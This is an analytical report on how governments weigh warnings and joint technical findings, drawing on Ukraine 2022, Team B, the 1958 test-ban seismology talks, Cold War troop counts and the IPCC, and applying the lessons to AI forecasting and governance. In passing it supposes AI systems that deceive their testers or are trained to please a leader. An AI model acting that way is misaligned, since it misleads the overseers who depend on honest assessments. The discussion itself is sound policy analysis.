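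In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people judge evidence partly by how plausible its conclusion already seems. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts found it plausible that Saddam Hussein was hiding banned weapons, so they read thin evidence as confirmation. In 2021 the same habit led European analysts to make the opposite mistake. A Russian invasion of Ukraine seemed irrational to them, so they found another explanation for strong evidence that one was coming.

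The Europeans had good reasons to think Russia's plan to invade Ukraine was irrational. A Western intelligence service had obtained Russian estimates suggesting that only 10% of Ukrainians would resist. Even that would have meant about 4 million people, far too many for the force Russia had assembled. The Europeans correctly concluded that the plan was likely to fail, but wrongly assumed that Putin knew this.

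The Iraq war also made American warnings less credible. One European foreign minister told the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, about having believed Washington in 2003. The Americans shared far more than usual in 2021 but often hid the sources of the most sensitive information, and the minister recalled them saying, "You have to take our word for it."

In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on the messenger, the message and the audience as well as the evidence. The messenger that warned Paris and Berlin had a bad record and had to leave out part of the message. Poland's experience suggests that new intelligence about something the audience already knew well might have helped. Poland's intelligence service knew neighbouring Belarus well and had thought the Russian troops there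 too weak to take Kyiv. It changed its mind in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about those troops.

Zelenskiy had other reasons to resist the warning. He feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and that Ukraine might then collapse without Russia sending any soldiers. In January 2022 he told Ukrainians to breathe deeply and not to rush out for food and matches. French and German officials were also telling him that the American warnings were nonsense. Many of his officials were uneasy, but one of them told the investigation that "everyone decided that the safest thing was to agree with the president".

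Most of the evidence suggests that Zelenskiy did not believe the Americans. But even if he had, he would still have had a reason to keep quiet. One general in Ukraine's military intelligence thinks that an open warning would have made millions flee and that the country would probably have fallen. The army's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, disagrees. He thinks that martial law in January or February would have let him prepare, and that its absence did Ukraine serious harm. Two days before the invasion, Ukraine's security council rejected martial law and chose a milder state of emergency instead.

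The Americans and British foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine but misjudged what would follow. According to The Intercept (2022), US intelligence reports predicted that Kyiv would fall in a week or two at most. Analysts had relied too much on Russia's own view of its army. This error had consequences before the war began. In November 2021, the Pentagon refused a request for more and better weapons from Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov. Reznikov compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine.

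Governments that saw an AI system correctly predict a rival's next dangerous model might also trust its prediction of who would win the AI race, even though that prediction could be much less reliable.

### A panel chosen to disagree

Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who advised the White House, thought that forecasts by the CIA and other agencies were too reassuring and underestimated the Soviet Union. They proposed that outside experts study the same secret data and write a rival estimate. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

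The critics had good reason to complain. The official estimate in 1964 predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 long-range missile launchers by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the estimators had wrongly assumed Moscow would be satisfied with a force no larger than America's.

The outsiders worked in three panels, two on technical questions and one on Soviet aims. The name "Team B" usually refers to the panel on aims, which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes led. This panel's answer was shaped by its instructions, which were to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimate implied, according to the opening of its report, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). Lawyers get similar instructions,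 and a skilled lawyer can make a good case for a claim that is probably false.

Team B concluded that the Soviet Union might soon expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly, and to win any war that followed. Garthoff, who had worked on CIA estimates himself, found that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. Team B expected 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984, but there were 235. It described a relentless build-up when Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of their military spending. It even found it ominous that nobody had detected a Soviet project to track submarines without using sound, so neither finding such a project nor failing to find one could have reassured it.

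In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the idea of an outside review legitimate and the technical panels useful, but said the membership of the panel on Soviet aims had predetermined the outcome. The agencies also sent fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate experts, and someone leaked a one-sided account of the dispute to the press.

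Three senators added their own opinions. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for political pressure to make the estimate bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that people who want to know why past estimates were wrong should naturally ask those who disagreed with them. He compared it to asking doubters of the "missile gap" to review that error in 1962. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without deciding who was right about the Soviet Union. His complaint is partly fair, but nobody could establish who was right in 1978.

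Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) argues that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and face strong opposition at home. The agencies' support is valuable then because the public assumes they have secret knowledge. Team B fits this account fairly well. President Gerald Ford was defending better relations with Moscow against critics in his own party during an election year. His administration let the analysts' critics write a competing assessment, though it did not order the analysts to change their own.

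Team B had little direct effect on the estimates. Garthoff says that some CIA statements about Soviet aims became more cautious, and that the exercise encouraged military intelligence chiefs who already shared Team B's views. It had more influence on public debate. In February 1978 Moynihan wrote that Team B's view of Soviet intentions had gone "from heresy to respectability" in official Washington. Officials who dislike a forecast can therefore get much of what they want without changing it, if they can produce a rival forecast that looks equally expert.

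### Officials who did change their minds

These three cases are famous because they went badly, so they may make leaders look more stubborn than they are. Experiments on less dramatic questions are more encouraging. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments across 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies that measured whether policies worked, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They valued larger studies more, and on average they did not mind whether a study came from a rich country or a poor one.

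In the other experiment, the researchers invited mayors to a session at the annual convention of Brazilian municipalities. They presented evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and handed out a printed summary. Columbia Business School reports that officials who attended were 33% more likely to have such letters in use 15 to 24 months later. Hjort and colleagues put the increase at 10 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 30% to 40%.

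That is a large effect for a single meeting and a leaflet, and it supports the view that officials sometimes fail to act only because they lack useful information. But a reminder letter is cheap, brings in money, is easy to cancel, and does not put a town at risk of conquest by a rival. Even so, most of the municipalities whose mayors heard the evidence were not using the letters at the end of the study.

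For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers, development workers and researchers to estimate the effects of aid programmes, showed them results from studies, and asked again. People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

A forecast of AI disaster is bad news and very uncertain, so both habits would matter. An official might raise his estimate of the danger less than he should, and he might treat an estimate of 20% the same way whether the plausible range was 15% to 25% or 1% to 60%. The Brazilian mayors' preference for larger studies shows that officials do notice some signs of quality, but the size of a study is much easier to judge than the reliability of a forecast.

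### The warnings of September 2026

American leaders received several public warnings about AI in September 2026. Early in the month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported. On 12 September his former chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". The Brazilian magazine Exame described a paper by more than 20 researchers who thought that months-long research projects might be automated by mid-2028. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press.

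These warnings had some advantages over a bare probability. OpenAI's agents had already broken into real computer systems, and the company heads were asking for limits on their own industry. But a sceptic could point to the executives' own interests, since rules that suit a large company may burden a small competitor. The executives also did not all agree, and ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Like Zelenskiy, the president could find experts to support whichever view he preferred.

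Donald Trump's early replies were dismissive. Axios reported that by 14 September he had rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he later said America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI.

The remark about guardrails is a claim that a good president can handle the dangers of AI, though it sounds like disbelief that the dangers exist. The refusal to brake is closer to a decision not to act whatever the danger, and it fits a leader who cares most about staying ahead. A forecast might change his mind about whether a president could control a dangerous system, but it would have less effect on his desire to win.

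The White House then took some action. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's term for artificial intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". His government had also agreed with China to hold talks on artificial intelligence.

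The accord resembles the Ukrainian council's choice of a state of emergency over martial law. A government that thought the warnings were worthless would have little reason to sign anything, but one that fully accepted them would probably want enforceable rules. Trump's public statements do not show whether he believed part of the warning or wanted to answer public concern without giving up much.

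None of these replies included a request to lower an estimate of the danger. Rovner's argument suggests that pressure to do so could come later. The president has now publicly promised not to slow AI down, and prominent people disagree with him. If a government forecaster announced that the race carried a 20% chance of disaster, the president's critics could cite an official figure, and officials would have a strong reason to want a lower one.

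### What an AI adviser would change

Stalin could frighten Golikov into altering reports. An AI forecasting system could not be frightened, and it would give the same answer to a furious president as to a calm one unless someone had trained it to please him. But the people who run it would still have careers to protect, and they could slant its data or decide that an alarming answer was too uncertain to pass on. Russian officials seem to have behaved like this before the invasion of Ukraine. An American intelligence official told the investigation that the Russian system rewards people for making things sound better than they are.

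A good adviser could also separate questions that people tend to confuse. European analysts reasoned that because an invasion would probably fail, Putin wouldn't order it. An adviser could have given separate probabilities that Russia would win, that Putin expected to win, and that he would attack. Officials might still have disagreed about what Putin expected, but they would have known that this was the source of their disagreement. The adviser could also have listed, months ahead, the troop movements that would distinguish a bluff from an invasion.

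Such a system might build trust slowly. American officials said that many foreign services respected the CIA more after February 2022 and wanted to work with it more closely. But the memory of Iraq had lasted almost twenty years, so one serious mistake might destroy as much trust in an AI forecaster as many good forecasts had built.

AI would also make it easier for leaders to get the answer they wanted. Ford's advisers had to recruit experts, give them access to secrets and wait months for Team B's report. A president with several AI systems could ask all of them in an afternoon. If each of five systems independently had a 20% chance of giving a reassuring answer, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did, and the president's staff could publish that one. To avoid this, two governments would have to agree on the forecaster and the question before either saw an answer.

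An AI adviser could do much less about the harm a leader risks by acting on a warning. It might have estimated how many people would flee if Zelenskiy announced that war was coming, and helped him find quieter ways to prepare, such as renting safe houses under the cover of a training exercise, as his military intelligence officers did. He would still have had to choose between risking a panic that week and being less prepared for an attack that might come the next month.

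## Technical findings that rivals reached together, and what became of them

Leaders can easily dismiss a warning that comes only from a rival or from officials they can overrule. A joint assessment, a finding of fact that experts or governments of rival states produce together, should be harder to dismiss because each leader's own people have signed it. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union asked their scientists to work out together whether a country could test nuclear weapons in secret. The scientists agreed on an answer in seven weeks, but less than five months later the Americans announced that part of it was wrong.

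### The network both sides accepted

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had led many doctors and scientists to call for a ban. Washington wanted a system for detecting violations before it signed anything, while Moscow wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists start by working out how to monitor a ban. Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, but he agreed in May 1958 to a meeting of scientists. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets saw the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible at all.

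The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own delegation, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. The physicist James Fisk led the Americans, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviets and brought a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

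The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air or the sea. Underground explosions were much harder, because the only nuclear one they had records of was Rainier, an American test in Nevada in September 1957 with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons). They relied on the first movement of the ground to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should move up first at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should move down first at some of them.

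The number of stations depended on the smallest explosion the network had to detect. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts and thought that existing earthquake stations could deal with underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations worldwide to identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides accepted this compromise.

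They left two problems unsolved. The West wanted inspectors to visit every suspicious event that the network could not identify, while Moscow wanted a veto over each visit. The experts also estimated "on the basis of existing data" that 20 to 100 such events a year would be earthquakes that looked like five-kiloton explosions, according to their report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The two governments had not agreed what to do if better data changed that estimate.

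### Better data that suited one side

In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions. Their seismic waves were only about 60% as large as scientists had expected from the Rainier results, and the first movement was harder to read. Senior officials discussed this on 30 December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Fisk told them that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old, but that further tests could move the estimates either way. The officials decided to show the Soviets the results before releasing them to the press.

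On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the network would meet its 90% standard only for events of about 20 kilotons, not five. A few weeks later Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions. Each might require an inspection, which Moscow saw as an opportunity for spying. The new estimates made the treaty much less attractive to the Soviet Union.

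Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, presented a theory for muffling an explosion. If a bomb went off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would flex and spring back instead of crumbling. The seismic waves could be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb. An American panel under Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* sets out the panel's proposals for repairing the network. Each post could have about 100 seismometers instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart could fill the gaps between posts in earthquake zones.

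Soviet officials had good reasons to suspect a pretext. The US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed a ban, and RAND had begun work on muffling at the suggestion of Edward Teller, one of the ban's best-known opponents. At the December meeting, the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, had agreed that it would look better for America if the talks collapsed over controls than over disarmament.

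There was also good evidence that the science was done honestly. The new measurements came from more stations and greater distances. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, helped present the muffling theory to the Soviets. When better records showed in 1962 that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes than the Americans had thought, American officials said so and later asked for fewer inspections.

But none of this could have shown the Soviets in January 1959 whether the Americans were sharing the new data in good faith. An honest American scientist with bad news would have shared it, and so would an official who wanted to prevent a treaty.

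### The same records, read in two ways

For most of 1959 the Soviets refused to consider the American data. They treated the 1958 report as binding and pointed out that the Americans had not used the type of seismograph it specified. In November they sent experts to a new technical meeting. The historian Barth reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Fedorov said the experts' report, unlike the Bible, was not open to many interpretations. Fisk replied that no existing instrument, Soviet or otherwise, met the specification.

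The sides also disagreed about which measurements to use. Seismic waves are weak between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, because a layer deep in the Earth scatters them. The Soviets wanted to leave out stations in this "shadow zone", whose readings made explosions look weaker than they were. The Americans insisted on using every station, and their statistician, John Tukey, said almost any other statistician would find the Soviet method very peculiar.

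These choices led to two formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons. The Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviets M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. An increase of one in magnitude means waves ten times as large. The formulas nearly agree for big explosions but differ by more than half a unit of magnitude at one kiloton. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets that only 3,000 were. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

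Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments, or that the Americans had orders to emphasise technical disagreement. Still, every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was a good idea. The group could not write a joint conclusion, so the Soviet, American and British delegations each attached their own.

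Later tests make it possible to check both formulas. Richards and Zavales give equations that seismologists published in 1981 for the Nevada test site and in 1992 for part of the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Here are the magnitudes each formula predicts, though the comparison is rough because seismologists have used slightly different magnitude scales.

| Size of explosion | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada, later data | Kazakhstan, later data |
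|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

For small explosions in Nevada, the correct value was about halfway between those given by the two formulas. In Kazakhstan, where the Americans most wanted to catch cheating, explosions were easier to detect than even the Soviets had claimed. The Soviets had offered some evidence of this in March 1960, when they set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. The report fits what seismologists now expect. Latter rejected it at the time because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it, so the Americans also dismissed accurate data that supported their rival's position.

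Romney's estimate was much too pessimistic. He had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have worked far better than its designers expected. But the experts had been right partly for the wrong reasons, because the first movement of the ground turned out to be a very unreliable clue that background noise often hides. Seismologists discovered in the early 1960s that explosions produce much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes of similar size. This was a better clue, but it came too late for the negotiators.

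### From a full ban to a partial one

The two governments made some progress without settling their scientific dispute. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and in March the Soviet Union accepted that threshold, provided both sides also stopped smaller tests for the time being. Seismologists could measure magnitude directly, so the two sides did not have to agree on how many kilotons the limit represented.

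But the argument over inspections continued. The Americans had asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and by early 1963 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten. Khrushchev would allow two or three. In July they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

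This is one of the better cases for the view that shared knowledge can bring agreement. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Khrushchev all apparently wanted a full ban, and if they had known how few earthquakes would look like explosions, they would have had much less to argue about. But better knowledge might not have been enough. The Americans would have worried about muffled tests, the Soviets would still have feared spies, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept a full ban.

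### How many soldiers were in Central Europe?

Rivals may also disagree about a number from the start. In October 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. NATO wanted each side to cut its ground troops there to about 700,000. In 1978 the Pact accepted that target, on condition that each side used its own figures for its own forces.

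The West had estimated in 1973 that the Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area. The Pact gave no figure until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. NATO updated its own estimates that December, which left a gap of more than 150,000. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) shows that, to reach 700,000 soldiers, the Pact would have to withdraw more than 260,000 by the Western count but 105,000 by its own, not many more than the 91,000 that NATO would have to withdraw. When the two sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

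Part of the difference may have come from honest differences in method. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted everyone who did the work of a ground force, so a soldier in army uniform who did some other job could appear in NATO's count but not in the Pact's. The Americans also had trouble with such categories. In December 1973, weeks after the West presented its figures, the CIA (1973) and the Pentagon's intelligence agency raised their estimate of all Pact forces in the area from 1,040,000 to about 1,130,000. They hardly changed the number of ground troops, but warned that sorting personnel by uniformed service was a major problem.

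NATO wanted to compare the forces division by division. The Pact replied that this was a way to gather intelligence, and that NATO couldn't promise the comparison would explain the gap. Neither side was in much of a hurry. Moscow had joined the talks in return for a wider European conference, and Washington had used them to resist congressional pressure to bring American troops home. Bluth's study of East German archives shows that the Pact also hoped to keep its advantages while limiting West Germany's army.

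In July 1988, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact allies that they had to publish exact figures on their forces, according to RRCHNM's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988). "We can no longer hide anything," Yazov said. NATO already knew the Pact's strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, so it would notice if the figures were too low, and inspectors would find out on the spot if they were too high. In October, a British defence minister was still complaining to Parliament about the Pact's "continuing failure" to publish proper data, according to Hansard's *Warsaw Pact Central Front Forces*.

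The Pact published its figures on 30 January 1989. American officials called them "in the right ballpark", the Los Angeles Times reported in *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. Figures in Air & Space Forces Magazine show that the Pact admitted to having 59,470 tanks, more than the 51,500 NATO had counted. The argument had moved from the Pact's forces to NATO's. The same figures show that the Pact put NATO's tanks at 30,690, while NATO put them at 16,424. The counts differed partly because the two sides treated equipment in storage differently.

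Nobody reconciled the old troop counts. The Vienna talks closed in February 1989 without an agreement, and new talks covering a larger area began in March. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had said that figures "should not become an obstacle to politics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. The Soviet Union had already announced that it would cut its army by 500,000 men. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, which inspectors could count more easily than people. The political decision to reduce forces came before agreement on the numbers and made it easier to reach.

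### Shared figures for mining the seabed

Rival negotiators have sometimes agreed on a finding and stood by it. In the 1970s, governments negotiating a law of the sea treaty had to decide how much mining companies should pay for taking metals from the deep seabed. Many poorer countries expected enormous profits and wanted large payments, while richer countries warned that high charges would kill the industry. Nobody had yet run a commercial seabed mine, so neither group had real accounts to support its claims.

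A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of a mine's costs and income. Delegates could propose a fee or a tax and see how it would affect a company's profit. They had reason to distrust an American model, but the team explained the model's assumptions at informal seminars, and the results counted against proposals from both rich and poor countries. The delegates agreed on detailed financial terms that let a company choose between a charge on production alone and a lower charge plus a share of its profits. Negotiators on acid rain later used a shared model in a similar way.

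The United States voted against the treaty in April 1982 anyway. President Reagan objected to limits on production, to rules that would make companies share technology, and to the small influence America would have over the new seabed authority. Better estimates of a mine's profits could not have resolved those objections. In 1994 governments changed the mining rules to meet many of them and dropped most of the financial terms that the model had helped to produce, but the United States has still not joined the treaty.

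The model was meant to settle an argument about money, and it did. It may not have been very accurate, since no commercial deep-sea mine had opened by 1994, but delegates could still use it to compromise because they all accepted the same assumptions.

### Twenty years of work on a test ban

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts at Sweden's suggestion, which gave scientists another chance to help with a full test ban. Its members came from Eastern, Western and neutral countries. They designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and ran large trials of it in 1984 and 1991. They redesigned much of it after the second trial and began a third in 1995.

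The group had instructions not to judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a treaty. This avoided a problem that Richards and Zavales see in the earlier talks, where governments asked scientists how well a network would work and then treated the answer as a decision on whether that performance was acceptable. The group could report that the system detected explosions down to a certain size and leave governments to argue about whether smaller ones mattered.

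The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests called for a network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, along with other kinds of sensor. The total of 170 seismic stations happens to match the number in the Geneva plan almost forty years earlier. Governments started building the network without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

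The treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and some opponents argued that small or muffled tests could escape detection. China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The experts' finding about what the network could detect held up well, but governments still disagreed about how much undetected testing they could accept and whether they might want to test again.

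### Agreeing about Iran's missiles

Rivals can also agree on a finding that does not address the main source of their dispute. In November 2010, the leaders of Russia and the NATO countries announced in Lisbon that they had agreed on a joint assessment of the threat from ballistic missiles and would explore cooperation on missile defence. Russia wanted a legal guarantee that American interceptors in Europe would never threaten its nuclear forces, and proposed a system in which each side would defend its own sector. NATO refused to hand over responsibility for protecting its members and wanted two separate systems that shared information. They made little progress, and NATO suspended practical cooperation in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea.

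The joint assessment covered missiles from other countries, but Moscow's main fear was that American defences might stop Russian missiles. The two sides could have agreed on every detail of Iran's programme without easing that fear. Similarly, Washington and Beijing could agree on how easily criminals might misuse AI and still not know what the other would do with its own superintelligence.

In May 2009, the EastWest Institute, a private research organisation, published a study of Iran by American and Russian experts. They concluded that Iran did not pose an imminent threat with long-range missiles, and that the missile defences the United States planned to put in Poland and the Czech Republic would not reliably stop such missiles. That September, President Obama cancelled the plan, saying Iran's shorter-range missiles were developing faster than expected. His reasoning was partly consistent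 with the study, but the timing does not prove that he followed it. The experts did not speak for their governments, which probably made it easier for them to agree but also meant neither government had to accept their conclusions.

### What protected a finding

The findings on seabed mining and on the later test-ban network held, but the treaties they were meant to support still ran into trouble.

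| Case | Did the finding hold? | What blocked or limited agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Test detection, 1958 | No, though the network would have worked | Doubts about detection, and inspections |
| Troop numbers, 1973–89 | The sides never had one | The disputed count, and little wish for a deal |
| Seabed mining | Yes | American objections to other parts of the treaty |
| Test detection, 1976–96 | Yes, through several revisions | Ratification, and the wish to keep testing possible |
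| Missile threats, 2010 | It was not the main dispute | Russian fears about American interceptors |

These are a few well-known cases, so they cannot show how often joint findings succeed. But the two groups of test-ban experts worked on nearly the same problem, and the differences between the groups suggest what helps a finding last.

The experts of 1958 met for one summer and gave diplomats a report. When new data arrived, no joint group existed to examine them, and the side that had produced them also had to argue for them. The later group kept meeting for twenty years and expected every trial to change its design, so nobody had reason to accuse a rival of breaking an agreement when a result was disappointing. Under the 1996 treaty, a technical change that the executive council recommends takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days.

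Rules about new tests can also make alarming results more believable. In the earlier example, a secret test gave an alarming result 75% of the time if the danger was real and 25% of the time if it was not, so one alarming result raised an estimate of 10% to 25%. Suppose Washington can run three such tests and will announce an alarming result if it gets at least one. It would do so 98% of the time if the danger was real and 58% of the time if it was not, so the announcement should raise Beijing's estimate from 10% to only about 16%. If Washington had to announce each test beforehand and publish the result whatever it was, Beijing could give each result its full weight.

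Rivals can also run the tests together. In 1960 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for joint seismic research, but the two governments could not agree on how to keep nuclear explosions meant for research from helping weapon designers. An AI test could raise a similar problem if each side learned from it how to build a more capable system. Inspectors could still watch a rival's test without seeing how the system worked, as in some designs for a shared AI forecaster.

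The rules for revising findings also need limits, because either side could abuse a right to reopen them at any time. In 1959, Moscow suspected that Washington was reopening a settled question to delay a treaty. Fixed review dates would make such abuse harder, but they suit slow-moving subjects best. American scientists waited about a year between their first contained underground explosion and the next ones that gave them useful data. AI companies release new models every few months, so a finding about what developers can safely control might be out of date before the first review.

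## What assessments of climate, ozone and acid rain changed

Environmental scientists have kept some joint findings up to date for decades, often for governments that wanted different answers. Their best-known body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) suggest that unofficial meetings between Americans and Chinese could be a step towards an "IPCC for AI". The IPCC has persuaded the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia to approve the same findings, but governments have cut greenhouse gases much less than the pollutants that cause ozone loss and acid rain.

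### Scientists write, governments approve

Volunteer scientists assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They work in three groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit warming. More than 800 authors and editors from 85 countries worked on the assessment of 2013 and 2014. Experts comment on the first draft, both experts and governments comment on the second, and governments comment again before the report is final. The group on limiting warming received over 38,000 comments.

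Government delegates approve each volume's short Summary for Policymakers line by line, while the authors check that every change agrees with the chapters. The governments then "accept" the chapters as a whole without debating their wording (IPCC, 2021). Approving the summary requires consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence until it accepts the wording. In April 2014 some governments wanted to name "economic growth" as a cause of rising emissions, while Saudi Arabia and China preferred "economic activities". They settled on growth in "global population and economic activities".

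De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that this procedure makes governments active participants and gives them ownership of the text. That makes it harder for them to disown the text later, but it also gives each delegate a reason to fight over a sentence before agreeing to it.

### Four figures cut in Berlin

The 2014 meeting, in Berlin, had to approve the summary on limiting emissions. The scientists who drafted it wanted to show emissions for four groups of countries, grouped by the World Bank's income classification. They said that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), several developing countries replied that classifying countries by a single year's income ignored history, and that negotiators would use the figures in talks on a new climate agreement. These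 countries had interests at stake, because the 1992 climate treaty put most duties on rich countries, and China, which the World Bank then classed as upper-middle-income, would have appeared in a separate group from the poorest.

A smaller group argued for three days without agreeing. The governments then deleted four figures, three that used income groups and one that used regions, along with the related text. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others also opposed any reference to the chapters containing the deleted material, so the governments removed those references too. Saudi Arabia still filed a formal reservation about grouping countries by income, and nine other countries joined it, according to Inter Press Service's *IPCC Climate Report Calls for “Major Institutional Change”* (2014).

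The economist Robert Stavins had helped lead the chapter on international agreements. In a letter to the working group's leaders, he wrote that delegates had removed almost 75% of his part of the summary in about two hours, late at night (Stavins 2014, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*). Many of them were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, and they struck out anything that might weaken their position there. He blamed the procedure rather than the delegates, because it had given them a conflict of interest. He told the Rainforest Journalism Fund that he gave in because refusing could have meant losing the whole summary.

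Chris Field, who had co-chaired another working group, told the same outlet that the approved text was "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", though some sentences had so many qualifications that they looked like Christmas trees. He and Stavins could both be right, since deleting a graph does not make the remaining sentences false, and the full chapters kept the missing material. But the deleted parts covered which countries' emissions were growing and how well international agreements had worked, the subjects negotiators were fighting over.

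Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the group's leaders, saw scientists as mapmakers and politicians as the navigators who choose the route. He denied that politicians had written the summary, but said in PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) that the real difficulty was that facts and values were entangled. An AI assessment would face the same difficulty. The US and Chinese governments might both approve a statement that some AI systems deceive their testers, then remove the graph showing whose systems do it most.

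### Accepted but not welcomed

Governments can disown a text even after they have accepted it. In October 2018 the IPCC released a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, Poland, almost every country wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia would only "note" it. American delegates said that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not mean that the United States endorsed it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018). The State Department told reporters the same, according to Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*. The countries never agreed whether to welcome or note the report, and the conference ended by welcoming its "timely completion".

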